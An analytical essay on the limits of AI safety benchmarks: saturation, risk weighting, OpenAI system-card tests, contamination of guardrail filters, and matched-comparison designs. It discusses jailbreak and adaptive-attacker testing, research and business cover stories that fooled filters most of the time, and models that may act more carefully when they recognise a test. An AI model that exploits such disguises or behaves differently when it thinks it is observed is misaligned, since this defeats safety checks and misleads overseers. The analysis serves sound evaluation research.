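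They also sorted the benchmarks using the Rumsfeld matrix, which classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. They placed 170 benchmarks under "known knowns", which are documented risks with established tests, and 33 under "known unknowns", which are risks that people expect but don't fully understand. Another five fell under "unknown knowns", which are problems that researchers understand in other fields but overlook in safety testing, and two fell under "unknown unknowns", which are unforeseen.

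The review includes SORRY-Bench and AdvBench, but not SOSBench:

| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 | SORRY-Bench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests known knowns | 170 | Yes | No (known unknowns) |
| Uses fixed data | 186 | Yes | Yes |
| Relies mainly on pass or fail | 166 | Yes | Partly |
| Tests single exchanges | 143 | Yes | Yes |
| Bases its definitions or measures on outside standards | 79 | Yes | No |
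| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | Yes | Partly |
| Grades severity | 36 | No | No |

Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity give a principled reason for their grades. The others rely on the authors' judgement or a model's, or give no reason.

The figure of 170 out of 210 is not specific to lists of harmful requests, because Yu and colleagues defined safety broadly enough to include tests of social bias, medical imaging and self-driving cars. They also ended their review when no new patterns appeared, which is a better way to find the range of practices than to measure how common each one is. They describe the counts as indicating trends.

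The matrix is the least convincing part. Someone has to think of a request before it can go on a list, so fixed lists will nearly always test known risks. That makes AdvBench's place among the known unknowns odd, though it probably reflects the attack published with the benchmark. It also seems unlikely that many benchmarks could count as testing unknown unknowns, because writing a test for a risk makes that risk known.

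The criticism about likelihood and severity is much stronger. A refusal rate shows how often a model fails on the listed requests, but not how often users make such requests. Yu and colleagues suggest a rough correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They took refusal rates from AIR-BENCH 2024, whose categories come from regulations and company policies, and the frequency of each subject from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku refused 85% of requests about violence and extremism and 81% of those for sexual content, which looks like a small difference. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real queries and violence 0.79%. The estimates are therefore about 11,500 answered requests for sexual content per million queries, and 1,200 about violence. For self-harm, which was much rarer and which the model refused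 98% of the time, the figure is about 11. (One of the paper's tables mixes up violence and sexual content; these numbers follow its full results.)

This calculation assumes that models treat real requests like the benchmark's, which is doubtful. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat's users are not typical of everyone. The calculation leaves out severity too, although one reply that encourages self-harm may do more damage than a thousand pieces of erotic fiction for adults.

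To include severity, they estimated the annual cost of copyright violations for a service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries. They started from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench's copyright requests with human-written jailbreaks:

3.65 million × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

The factors are the number of queries a year, the share that are jailbreak attempts, the failure rate, the chance that an infringement leads to legal action, and a typical award of damages. Yu and colleagues round the result to $10,000 and present it as an illustration. Only one of the five numbers comes from the benchmark, and the other four are weaker. The share of jailbreak attempts, for example, includes attempts of every kind, because nobody knows how many concern copyright.

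The award is also the wrong figure for calculating an expected cost, because it is the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale. An expected cost needs the ordinary average, which a few huge awards raise. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the spread that Yu and colleagues report implies an average about 13 times higher and an annual cost closer to $180,000.

Some safety researchers doubt that this kind of calculation suits AI at all, because serious failures may come from the way people, software and institutions interact. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty, and that engineers in those fields still use rough estimates to compare orders of magnitude. This defence seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the result as a forecast.

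Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health difficulties. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for OpenAI's model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, a difference that a failure rate does not measure. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such help, and on grading by a model, which matched an expert's grading on 77% of 30 sampled replies.

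## When nearly every model passes: OpenAI's retired test set

A failure rate stops being useful for comparing models when nearly all of them get the same one. With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card that reports its safety tests and known risks. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) included results on OpenAI's standard set of requests for content that its policies prohibit, such as hateful material and advice on crime. Recent models had passed almost all of it, and OpenAI wrote that the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. The company planned to stop publishing those results soon and to report a harder set, called Production Benchmarks, instead.

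On both sets, a grading model checks each reply against OpenAI's policy, and the score is the share of replies that pass. A higher score is better, unlike on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and SOSBench, where lower rates are better.

The GPT-5 card reports results on both sets, so readers can see what the change achieved. On the standard set, GPT-5's reasoning version differed slightly from its predecessor, o3, on requests for personal data, which OpenAI attributed to chance. On the harder set, GPT-5's faster version differed from GPT-4o by more than chance would explain in four categories: it did better on violent and nonviolent crime, and worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the failed replies on sexual exploitation and judged that they broke the policy but were low in severity.

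### Harder conversations, still fixed

The Production Benchmarks consist of conversations that resemble real ones with ChatGPT. They are in several languages, and most have several rounds of messages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

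Longer conversations make the test more realistic but not adaptive. The earlier messages are written in advance, the grader judges only the final reply, and the conversation ends if the model refuses.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July 2026, gives scores for seven reasoning models. This table shows four of them, in percent, and the gap in points between the best and worst of all seven:

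| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap across seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 95.5 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Nonviolent crime | 99.0 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 1.3 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 7.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 94.3 | 100 | 98.2 | 19.2 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 7.0 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 29.2 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 3.3 |
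| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 5.8 |

On the new set, all seven models score within 8 points of each other in six of the eight categories, and nonviolent crime already looks close to saturated. The gap is widest in gore, which covers only graphic or gratuitous descriptions. Help with actual violence belongs to a different category, so the test separates the models most on one of the less dangerous subjects.

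The rise in hate scores may reflect changes in the test as well as in the models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported hate scores of 82.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant and 90.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of the GPT-5.6 models, reported 100% for both of these earlier models. OpenAI had already merged its hate and harassment categories by May, so the merger can't explain the jump. OpenAI says in the August card that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should not compare scores from different cards. GPT-5.5 Instant's 17-point rise is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in six of the eight categories above.

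OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the newest card with a detailed account of the test. It keeps the Production Benchmarks but renames the score "safe completion rate". It reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across all the safety evaluations.

### How small the categories can be

Readers can infer the size of at least one category from the published scores. All 17 extremism scores in the May, July and August cards match multiples of 1/53 after rounding. For example, 52/53 is 98.1% and 49/53 is 92.5%. The category almost certainly has 53 conversations, so GPT-5.5's drop from 100% to 92.5% means it failed four of them.

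To decide whether a difference is more than chance, the May card uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the items on which two models got different verdicts. If the models are equally safe, each such item is like a coin toss. GPT-5.3 Instant passed all 53 extremism conversations and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three, so all three disagreements went against the newer model. The chance of three tosses all landing the same way, in either direction, is

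2 × (1/2)³ = 25%

This figure is far too high to rule out luck, and OpenAI did not mark the change as significant. With five failures it would be 6.3%, and with six it would be 3.1%. At the usual 5% threshold, a model could go from failing none of these conversations to failing more than 9% of them without the change counting as significant. This category has too few items to reliably detect small changes, which the standard set had stopped detecting because its items were too easy.

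### Filtering an easy test and replacing it

OpenAI made a similar change to its jailbreak test, which adds known jailbreaks to requests from OpenAI's own set, an idea taken from StrongREJECT. In August 2025, GPT-5's reasoning version passed 99.5% to 99.9% of each group of requests, and o3 passed 98.5% to 99.5%. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, including GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely, because the test was otherwise "highly saturated".

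Removing items that every model passes spreads the scores out but adds no information. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 950 of which every model passes. If one model fails 10 items and another fails 20, they score 99% and 98%. On the remaining 50 items, they score 80% and 60%. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 20, but it comes from the same failures, so McNemar's test would give the same result.

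New, harder items can reveal failures that the old ones missed. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced the jailbreak test with one in which attackers adjust their approach over several messages. Anthropic also added harder tests in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

### What OpenAI gained and lost

OpenAI has not published the conversations in the Production Benchmarks, so outsiders can't check the grading, look for repeats or run the test on another company's model. The standard set was also OpenAI's own, so this is a smaller loss than it sounds. But readers did lose a long series of results on the same test. Each card now includes a fair comparison of a few models, with a warning not to extend it to earlier ones.

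Secrecy also makes contamination less likely, which is always a rival explanation for high scores.

The way OpenAI chose the cases is a bigger problem for interpreting the scores. If two models each fail 5% of difficult conversations, but not the same ones, a test made up of the first model's failures will make the second look almost perfect, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI built its benchmark from its older models' failures, so the benchmark favours its newer models and would probably favour a competitor's model as well.

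Luck adds to this effect. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each of 1,000 conversations. One run produces about 200 failures, which the developer makes into a test. If the same model takes that test, it will pass about 160 of the 200 without having improved. OpenAI partly addresses this by publishing new scores for older models alongside the latest model's.

This kind of selection could explain some of a newer model's improvement, but not a decline. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on gore is therefore stronger evidence than an equally large rise would have been.

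The choice of cases matters even more for one of the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. Those models did worse than Astra, which the company says was to be expected. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training. This is a sensible check, but those prompts still target the older models' weaknesses, so the comparison still favors Astra.

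OpenAI said only that it would stop publishing the standard results, so it may still use the old test to check quickly whether a model's refusals have weakened, as other researchers do with AdvBench.

### Difficult cases and ordinary conversations

A test made of difficult cases can't show how often a model fails in everyday use, which OpenAI now estimates separately. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow the company to use their data. It had the new model rewrite the final reply in each one, and an automatic grader labelled the results. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the policy on harassment.

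On the Production Benchmarks, the same model failed 1.8% of conversations in the hate category, which includes harassment. That is 1,800 in 100,000, or roughly 200 times the estimate for ordinary use. The two figures don't cover exactly the same category, but comparing them indicates roughly how unusual the benchmark's cases are.

The methods can also give opposite results on whether a model has improved. The simulation predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score for sexual content on the Production Benchmarks improved from 94.4% to 94.8%. The predicted rise may be due to chance, because OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm for each category and did not correct for testing several. Testing ten unchanged categories this way would produce about one false alarm on average.

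Rewriting only the last reply has a limitation too, because the user's earlier messages were responses to GPT-5.5, and nobody knows what that person would have written to the newer model. A simulation on random conversations also provides little evidence about rare but very serious requests, so developers need a collection of difficult cases as well.

### Refusing once and refusing a hundred times

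The items in a fixed test don't get harder as models improve, and they don't follow up after a refusal as a persistent person would. OpenAI addressed the first problem by writing harder items, and a developer could also have a program regenerate the prompts at intervals. Neither approach tests how a model handles persistence if each item still ends after one response.

Suppose that a model gives harmful help on 0.5% of attempts, so that it scores 99.5%. If every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

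1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Real attempts are not independent. A model that firmly refuses a request will probably refuse it again in the same words, while one that is close to answering may give in on the next try. The same 0.5% average can therefore lead to very different results:

| Where the failures occur | Requests answered at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.5% chance on each attempt | 39% |
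| One request in 20 has a 10% chance on each attempt, and the others have none | 5% |
| One request in 200 always succeeds, and the others never do | 0.5% |

These figures assume that the person learns nothing from being refused. Someone who studies each refusal and changes tactics could do better than 39%, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed than the first. SOSBench shows how much this can matter, since its adaptive attacker overcame o4-mini after fixed jailbreaks had barely affected it. A score based on single attempts doesn't measure whether later attempts are more likely to succeed.

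OpenAI's newer jailbreak test directly measures how well a model withstands persistent attackers, who probe it over several messages and adjust to its answers. The card reports results for different numbers of attempts. With 100 attempts, the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. If the attempts were independent, a model that failed 0.5% of them on average would pass 61% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

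This kind of scoring also requires a very accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, a perfectly safe model would have about a 9.5% chance of having at least one of 100 replies flagged, and therefore of failing. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, which did worse than its predecessor on the test, and described the results as directional rather than definitive.

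In July 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI instead measured what an attacker must spend to get past a model's safeguards.

An adaptive test can become saturated too. OpenAI has a program play a user in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, so each conversation depends on what the tested model writes. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, three successive models scored 100%, 100% and 99.9% on the mental-health part, which was no longer difficult enough to distinguish between them.

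Resistance to jailbreaks does not always improve from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it changed how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, adds that this only partly solved the problem.

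### When a good answer is not a refusal

OpenAI changed both its tests and its idea of a good reply when it moved to safe-completions with GPT-5. It argues that choosing between answering and refusing works badly in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where detailed instructions can be dangerous even when a general explanation is harmless.

A model that receives 100 harmful requests might decline 60, answer 35 with safe general information and give dangerous help with 5. Its failure rate would be 40% under a judge that counts every non-refusal as a failure, but 5% under one that counts only dangerous content. If an older model refused 80 of the requests and gave dangerous help with the other 20, its failure rate would be 20% under either judge. That is half the newer model's rate under the first judge and four times its rate under the second.

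GPT-5.4 and o3 showed a similar contrast on SciHazard's requests. SOSBench's written policy allows safe partial answers, while SORRY-Bench's judge must decide whether such an answer "substantially" fulfils the request. Keyword matching, a common way to score AdvBench, would count nearly every safe partial answer as a failure.

OpenAI's own measure avoids this mistake, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on it, as it would on AdvBench. The GPT-6 Astra card therefore also plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both respects.

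### A new index built mainly on public tests

OpenAI moved to private conversations, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis went back to public lists for its Safety Index, which *Toward a safer future* introduced on 1 December 2026. The index combines the firm's own versions of four public tests with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. The public tests are FORTRESS, on threats to national security and public safety; CyberSecEval, on cyberattacks; Iris Safety; and OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that look harmful.

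The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that serve no legitimate purpose, including some in cybersecurity, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other subjects on which the right response is a matter of judgement. This avoids much of the disagreement that affects SORRY-Bench's overall score. But it also concentrates the index on subjects where developers have probably trained their models hardest to refuse, so blunt requests would soon be useless as a test.

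Each model's score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. The first share counts for more because Artificial Analysis considers the harms very serious.

The index also tests something different from OpenAI's cards. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks on the model alone, without the filters that protect the finished product. Artificial Analysis wants to imitate a motivated person, so it tests commercial models through their developers' services and runs open models on its own machines without any safety filters, as such a person could. A refusal from a commercial model may therefore come from the model or from a filter, and the firm distinguishes between the two. The difference may not matter to a customer, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether safety training worked, because a weak model behind a strong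 filter can get the same score as a well-trained one.

Models could score very differently on the index even if public lists of harmful requests no longer separate them. Suppose that refusals of harmful requests count twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 86. Another that refuses 98% and answers 95% would score 97. The 11-point gap would come entirely from the harmless requests, and the lists of harmful ones would be nearly saturated. Filters and the new adversarial test could also create differences that the public requests alone would not.

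Individual lists provide better evidence. In 2026, two years after HarmBench was published, its standard requests still clearly separated the models that Golchin and Wetter tested. AdvBench, only half a year older, barely separated most of them. The requests' initial difficulty seems to matter more than how long they have been public.

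## When test prompts reach the training data: ten safety filters on public and new prompts

HarmBench has been public since early 2024 and models still score differently on it, so publication alone doesn't make a list of harmful requests useless. But developers can train on a public list, deliberately or by accident, and a model's score can then improve more than its behaviour. The most striking evidence comes from a November 2025 study of safety filters, or guardrail models, a category that includes Llama Guard. The filter that did best on public prompts classified 91.0% of them correctly, but only 33.8% of newly written ones.

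### Four routes into the training data

Test prompts most obviously reach the training data through the web, since developers train their models on online text that includes published benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check it for overlap. This route probably matters less for refusal than for mathematics, because a page with a maths problem often includes the solution, whereas a page with a harmful request seldom shows a model declining it and may show one complying.

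Test prompts can reach training data more directly through safety-training sets, because these sets pair harmful requests with the verdict or reply that the developer wants. Developers often build them from published prompts. *JavelinGuard* (2025) describes filters trained partly on jailbreak collections that other researchers had released. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which covers a filter for Russian and English, reports that at least 27.1% of one Russian attack set overlapped with the filter's training data. The English version of that set showed little overlap, but it is a translation of the same items, so a text match would have missed most copies.

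Chat logs can contain test prompts too. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open chat model, checked public training sets against common benchmarks. A set of a million logged chatbot conversations matched 9.4% of HarmBench and 90.3% of Do-Anything-Now, a test made of jailbreaks from real users. This overlap could arise without anyone copying the test, since people share jailbreaks online and paste them into chatbots.

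The check counted a test item as overlapping if more than half of its tokens were in eight-token runs that it shared with a single training example. This rule can easily miss short requests. For example, changing the sixth word of a twelve-word request leaves unbroken runs of only five and six words. The Tulu team also tried matching by meaning, but could not reliably tell a paraphrase from a different request on the same subject.

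Paraphrases are the third route. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that reworded questions, online discussions and synthetic data can still carry a test's content after developers have removed exact copies. Synthetic data is common in safety training. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), Alibaba trained its filter on more than 1.19 million samples. The team collected seed prompts for each kind of harm and used language models to write similar ones. The report's description of the data doesn't say where the seeds came from, so readers can't tell whether they included published tests.

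The last route doesn't require any test items in the training data. A developer can train many versions of a model, run the benchmark on each and keep the one with the best score. If twenty versions had a true failure rate of 10%, and their results varied independently, the best of them would typically show a failure rate of about 7% on a list of 440 items. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another open model, describes a sensible precaution. The model's developers used six safety tests, including HarmBench, during training runs and kept four others, including StrongREJECT, for later.

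### When developers want the model to learn the test

A model that has memorised the solution to one maths problem may be unable to solve the next, so its correct answer can overstate its ability. But a model that has learned to refuse a particular harmful request does refuse it, as its developer wants. Jiang and colleagues even offer safety benchmarks as a resource for training. Keeping every known harmful request out of safety training would protect the test but make the model less safe.

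Overlap is therefore a problem only when the score improves more than the model's refusal of unseen requests does. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests, both on a published list and among comparable unseen requests, and training cuts the share on the list to 2%. If the share on unseen requests also falls to 2%, the list is still a good measure, even if every item was in the training data. If it falls only to 15%, the list shows an improvement of 18 points when the real one is 5.

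### The ten filters

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this kind of gap. The study gave ten publicly available filters 1,445 prompts, once each, and counted how often they flagged harmful prompts and passed harmless ones. The public part had 1,300 prompts: 800 harmful ones, from JailbreakBench and two collections of jailbreaks, and 500 harmless ones. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, 135 of them harmful. (The study's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, but its results fit a total of 1,445.)

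Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, and the largest fall on new prompts. Young gives separate results for nine of the ten filters. The tenth, a community version of LlamaGuard, caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall. The first three columns below are Young's figures, in percent and percentage points. The last column is an estimate of the fall on harmful prompts alone.

| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall | Fall on harmful prompts only |
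|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 47 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 26 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 2 |

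The last column matters because harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. A filter that lets nearly everything through will therefore score better on the public set, whatever it has memorised. The clearest case is LlamaGuard-3-8B. On the public set, it passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones, so nearly three quarters of its correct verdicts were on harmless prompts. Its score on harmful prompts alone barely falls between the public set and the new one.

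The estimates combine each filter's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts with its accuracy on the two sets. They assume that each filter did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general. This assumption hardly matters for Qwen3Guard, because its accuracy on harmful prompts fell by at least 53 points however it handled those ten.

Young concludes that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises best, but this may be too generous, because the filter classified only about half the harmful prompts correctly in either set. It let through just 12.5% of harmful prompts according to the error analysis, which implies that more than a third of its replies to them contained no readable verdict. In some of those replies, the filter answered the request instead of classifying it, which Young calls "helpful mode". This happened in 11.1% of Granite's replies and 13.6% of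 Nemotron's, and some of the answers contained the harmful content the filter was supposed to block.

### Contamination or harder prompts?

Chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points. Young suggests contamination as a possible explanation but accepts that the study can't prove it, and that the new prompts may have been of a different kind.

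Of the 145 new prompts, 47 presented a request as research and 28 as company business, so two cover stories account for more than half the set. The filters made mistakes on 76.6% of the research prompts and 96.8% of the business ones. On JailbreakBench's blunt requests, the filters' error rates ranged from 8.9% to 27.8%, depending on the category. Error rates on the two public collections of jailbreaks fell in between, at about 55% and 57%, although those prompts had been public for years. Disguise clearly matters, even among public prompts.

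One prompt set can be harder than another without any contamination. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested one small Olmo 3 model on both SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The model gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the SORRY-Bench prompts and 9.8% of the AILuminate prompts, but this gap alone doesn't show that it had trained on SORRY-Bench.

Qwen3Guard did well on the public jailbreaks, which most of the other filters did poorly on, so its results need a more specific explanation. Its total implies that it caught at least 88% of the jailbreaks, even if it also caught every one of JailbreakBench's harmful requests. It may have been trained on these jailbreaks. But its policy also has a category for prompts that openly try to override a model's instructions, as many well-known jailbreaks do. A filter trained to detect such prompts could catch hundreds of old jailbreaks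 that weren't in its training data and still miss a polite request from a supposed business consultant.

Scoring may also account for part of the fall. Qwen3Guard can return a third verdict, "controversial", for borderline prompts, and its developers report separate results for counting these as safe or unsafe. Young mentions only safe and unsafe verdicts when describing how the study read them. Borderline verdicts seem more likely on the new prompts, so how they were counted could matter. Some of the new prompts may also be wrongly labeled as harmful. One is a general question about what protects against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), which a good filter might allow.

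The best evidence of overlap concerns WildGuard-7B, which had the second-largest fall. Its developers trained it on WildGuardMix, which the Tulu team found matched 39.7% of the Do-Anything-Now test. That test comes from the same collection as at least half of Young's harmful public prompts. WildGuard-7B was therefore very probably trained on some of those prompts, though nobody has measured how much this raised its score.

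Young also tried seven sets of instructions with five of the filters. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young takes as a sign of real understanding. This test can't rule out memorisation, because the prompts stayed the same and a filter that had memorised them would be just as steady.

*GuardNet* (2026), which introduces another filter, reports a similar pattern. A widely used filter got a perfect score on a test that overlapped public data, and did less well on JailbreakBench, which GuardNet's developers treat as unseen but Young treats as public. Whether a prompt is "new" depends on the model's training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect. JailbreakBench also includes matching harmless requests, which would probably make it a harder test for a filter whether or not its prompts were new.

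### How a matched comparison would work

To separate contamination from difficulty, a tester needs old and new prompts that differ only in whether a model could have trained on them. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, describe a way to do this for mathematics and science questions. For each published question, they write two fresh versions with the same facts and answer, and keep these private until the test is over. The advantage of the published wording for question i is

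Dᵢ = Yᵢ − (Fᵢ₁ + Fᵢ₂) / 2

where Yᵢ is 1 if the model gets the published version right and 0 if not, and the two Fs are its results on the fresh versions. The average over all the questions is the model's advantage on the published wording.

Rewriting can make a question harder, so Opoku and Banahene repeat the comparison with a control bank of unpublished questions. If the model scores 8 points higher on the published wording than on the rewrite, and 3 points higher on the original wording of the control questions, earlier exposure could explain the remaining difference of about 5 points. Rewriting may affect the two banks differently, so they also show how the result changes with the size of that difference.

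They then tested how much such a comparison can miss by training four models on the exact wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases picks up only the 6-point difference, so it misses about three quarters of the effect (an estimated 76%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%). A heavily contaminated model can therefore pass a paraphrase check.

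Refusal tests would have a similar blind spot. A filter that learned to recognise 500 harmful requests in any wording would be useful, but it might still miss a new one. The comparison therefore needs new requests as well as new wordings. A tester could write 1,000 requests to the same specification for subject, bluntness and disguise, then publish a random half and keep the rest secret. Because the split is random, the halves should be about equally difficult.

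A year later, the tester would run both halves on models from before and after publication. Suppose that an older model answers 20% of the published half and 21% of the secret half, while a newer one answers 4% and 15%. The estimated effect of publication is

(15 − 4) − (21 − 20) = 10 percentage points

This figure would include the effects of deliberate training, accidental leaks and tuning to the score. With 500 requests in each half, the newer model's 11-point gap would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. The drawbacks are the wait and having to write twice as many requests as the public gets to use.

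### Little direct evidence on chat models

Young tested filters, which only classify prompts. It is much less clear how much contamination affects the refusal scores of chat models. No published study seems to have tested chat models on matched old and new harmful requests, or counted how many of SORRY-Bench's requests appear in an open training corpus.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for benchmark requests in a collection of safety-related text that they used to train models with about a billion parameters. The collection overlapped with 2 of AdvBench's 520 requests. It also overlapped with 196 of 1,000 requests from another benchmark, BeaverTails, as expected, since BeaverTails was one of its sources. We can infer little from either figure about the training data of commercial models, which is far larger and mostly secret.

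The same experiment shows that training on harmful material does more than teach a model the test prompts. Lu and colleagues ended the first round of training with the safety text for one model and ordinary web text for another, then trained both in the same way. At first, the two models refused about equally often. Further training to match people's preferences then lowered both models' refusal rates on AdvBench, by 8.4 points for the model trained on the safety text and 11.7 points for the other. Lu and colleagues had removed the overlapping prompts before this comparison, so the benefit extended to requests that were not in the safety text.

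The Tulu team's check has figures for HarmBench but not for AdvBench or SORRY-Bench. An overlap count shows only that a model could have learned the items, not how much the score changed or whether refusal of other requests improved just as much.

### Why a longer list doesn't help

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) give a formal argument that static tests fail once the quantity they measure has shifted. They test whether a model that answers questions from documents declines when those documents are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which they distinguish from refusing harmful requests. But the mathematics applies to any score between 0 and 1.

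Let D be the largest gap that develops between the rate that the list originally measured and the rate that it is now supposed to measure. Let e be the largest error that the tester can accept. If D is greater than e, the probability that a static test with n items is at some point wrong by more than e is at least

1 − 2exp(−2n(D − e)²)

The test result can be within e of the truth only if a sampling error of at least D − e cancels part of the gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a sampling error that large is at most 2exp(−2n(D − e)²), and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

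Suppose that D is 10 percentage points and e is 5. The probability of too large an error is then at least 78% for SORRY-Bench's 440 items, at least 85% for AdvBench's 520, and almost 100% for SOSBench's 3,000. These figures assume that the items are independent, but AdvBench's near-duplicates are not. A longer list makes the failure more likely because random error is less likely to hide the gap.

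The theorem assumes a value for D and doesn't measure it. If the true gap were 2 points, the result wouldn't be a concern for a tester who could accept an error of 5. The proof also treats the model as fixed while the relevant questions change, whereas contamination changes the model by training it on the same questions used to test it. Its score on those questions then no longer behaves like its score on a random sample. The exact percentages are therefore only illustrative, but the general point still holds because averaging over more items reduces random error but not an error that they all share.

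### Recognising a test

A model can also do better on a test without having seen any of its items, because it may behave more carefully than usual when it recognises a test. Unlike memorisation, which should give no advantage on new requests, test recognition could help on any request that looks like part of a test. AdvBench's short, openly criminal instructions may be easy to recognise, because few ordinary conversations begin that way.

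OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. These signs don't show that the model refused more requests as a result. A tester could check by giving the model the same new requests in two settings, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary use. A higher refusal rate in the first setting would suggest that benchmark scores overstate the model's safety. OpenAI's simulations with past ChatGPT conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than a list of one-line requests would.

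Test recognition is an unlikely explanation for Young's results, because a filter's whole job is to classify whatever prompt it gets.

### Keeping the items private

Some testers keep their items secret. The company Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, runs them on new models and publishes the scores, but withholds the items "so they stay out of training data". In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had results from 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

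When a benchmark keeps its prompts private, outsiders can't check them. Researchers could count AdvBench's near-duplicates and question some of SOSBench's requests only because both lists were open to them. A private list might have the same faults unnoticed for years. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize tests that withhold their answers, because researchers have to rely on a central evaluator and can't easily study the errors or repeat the work. Gray Swan publishes its methods and chart data, which helps, but readers still have to trust its choice of requests.

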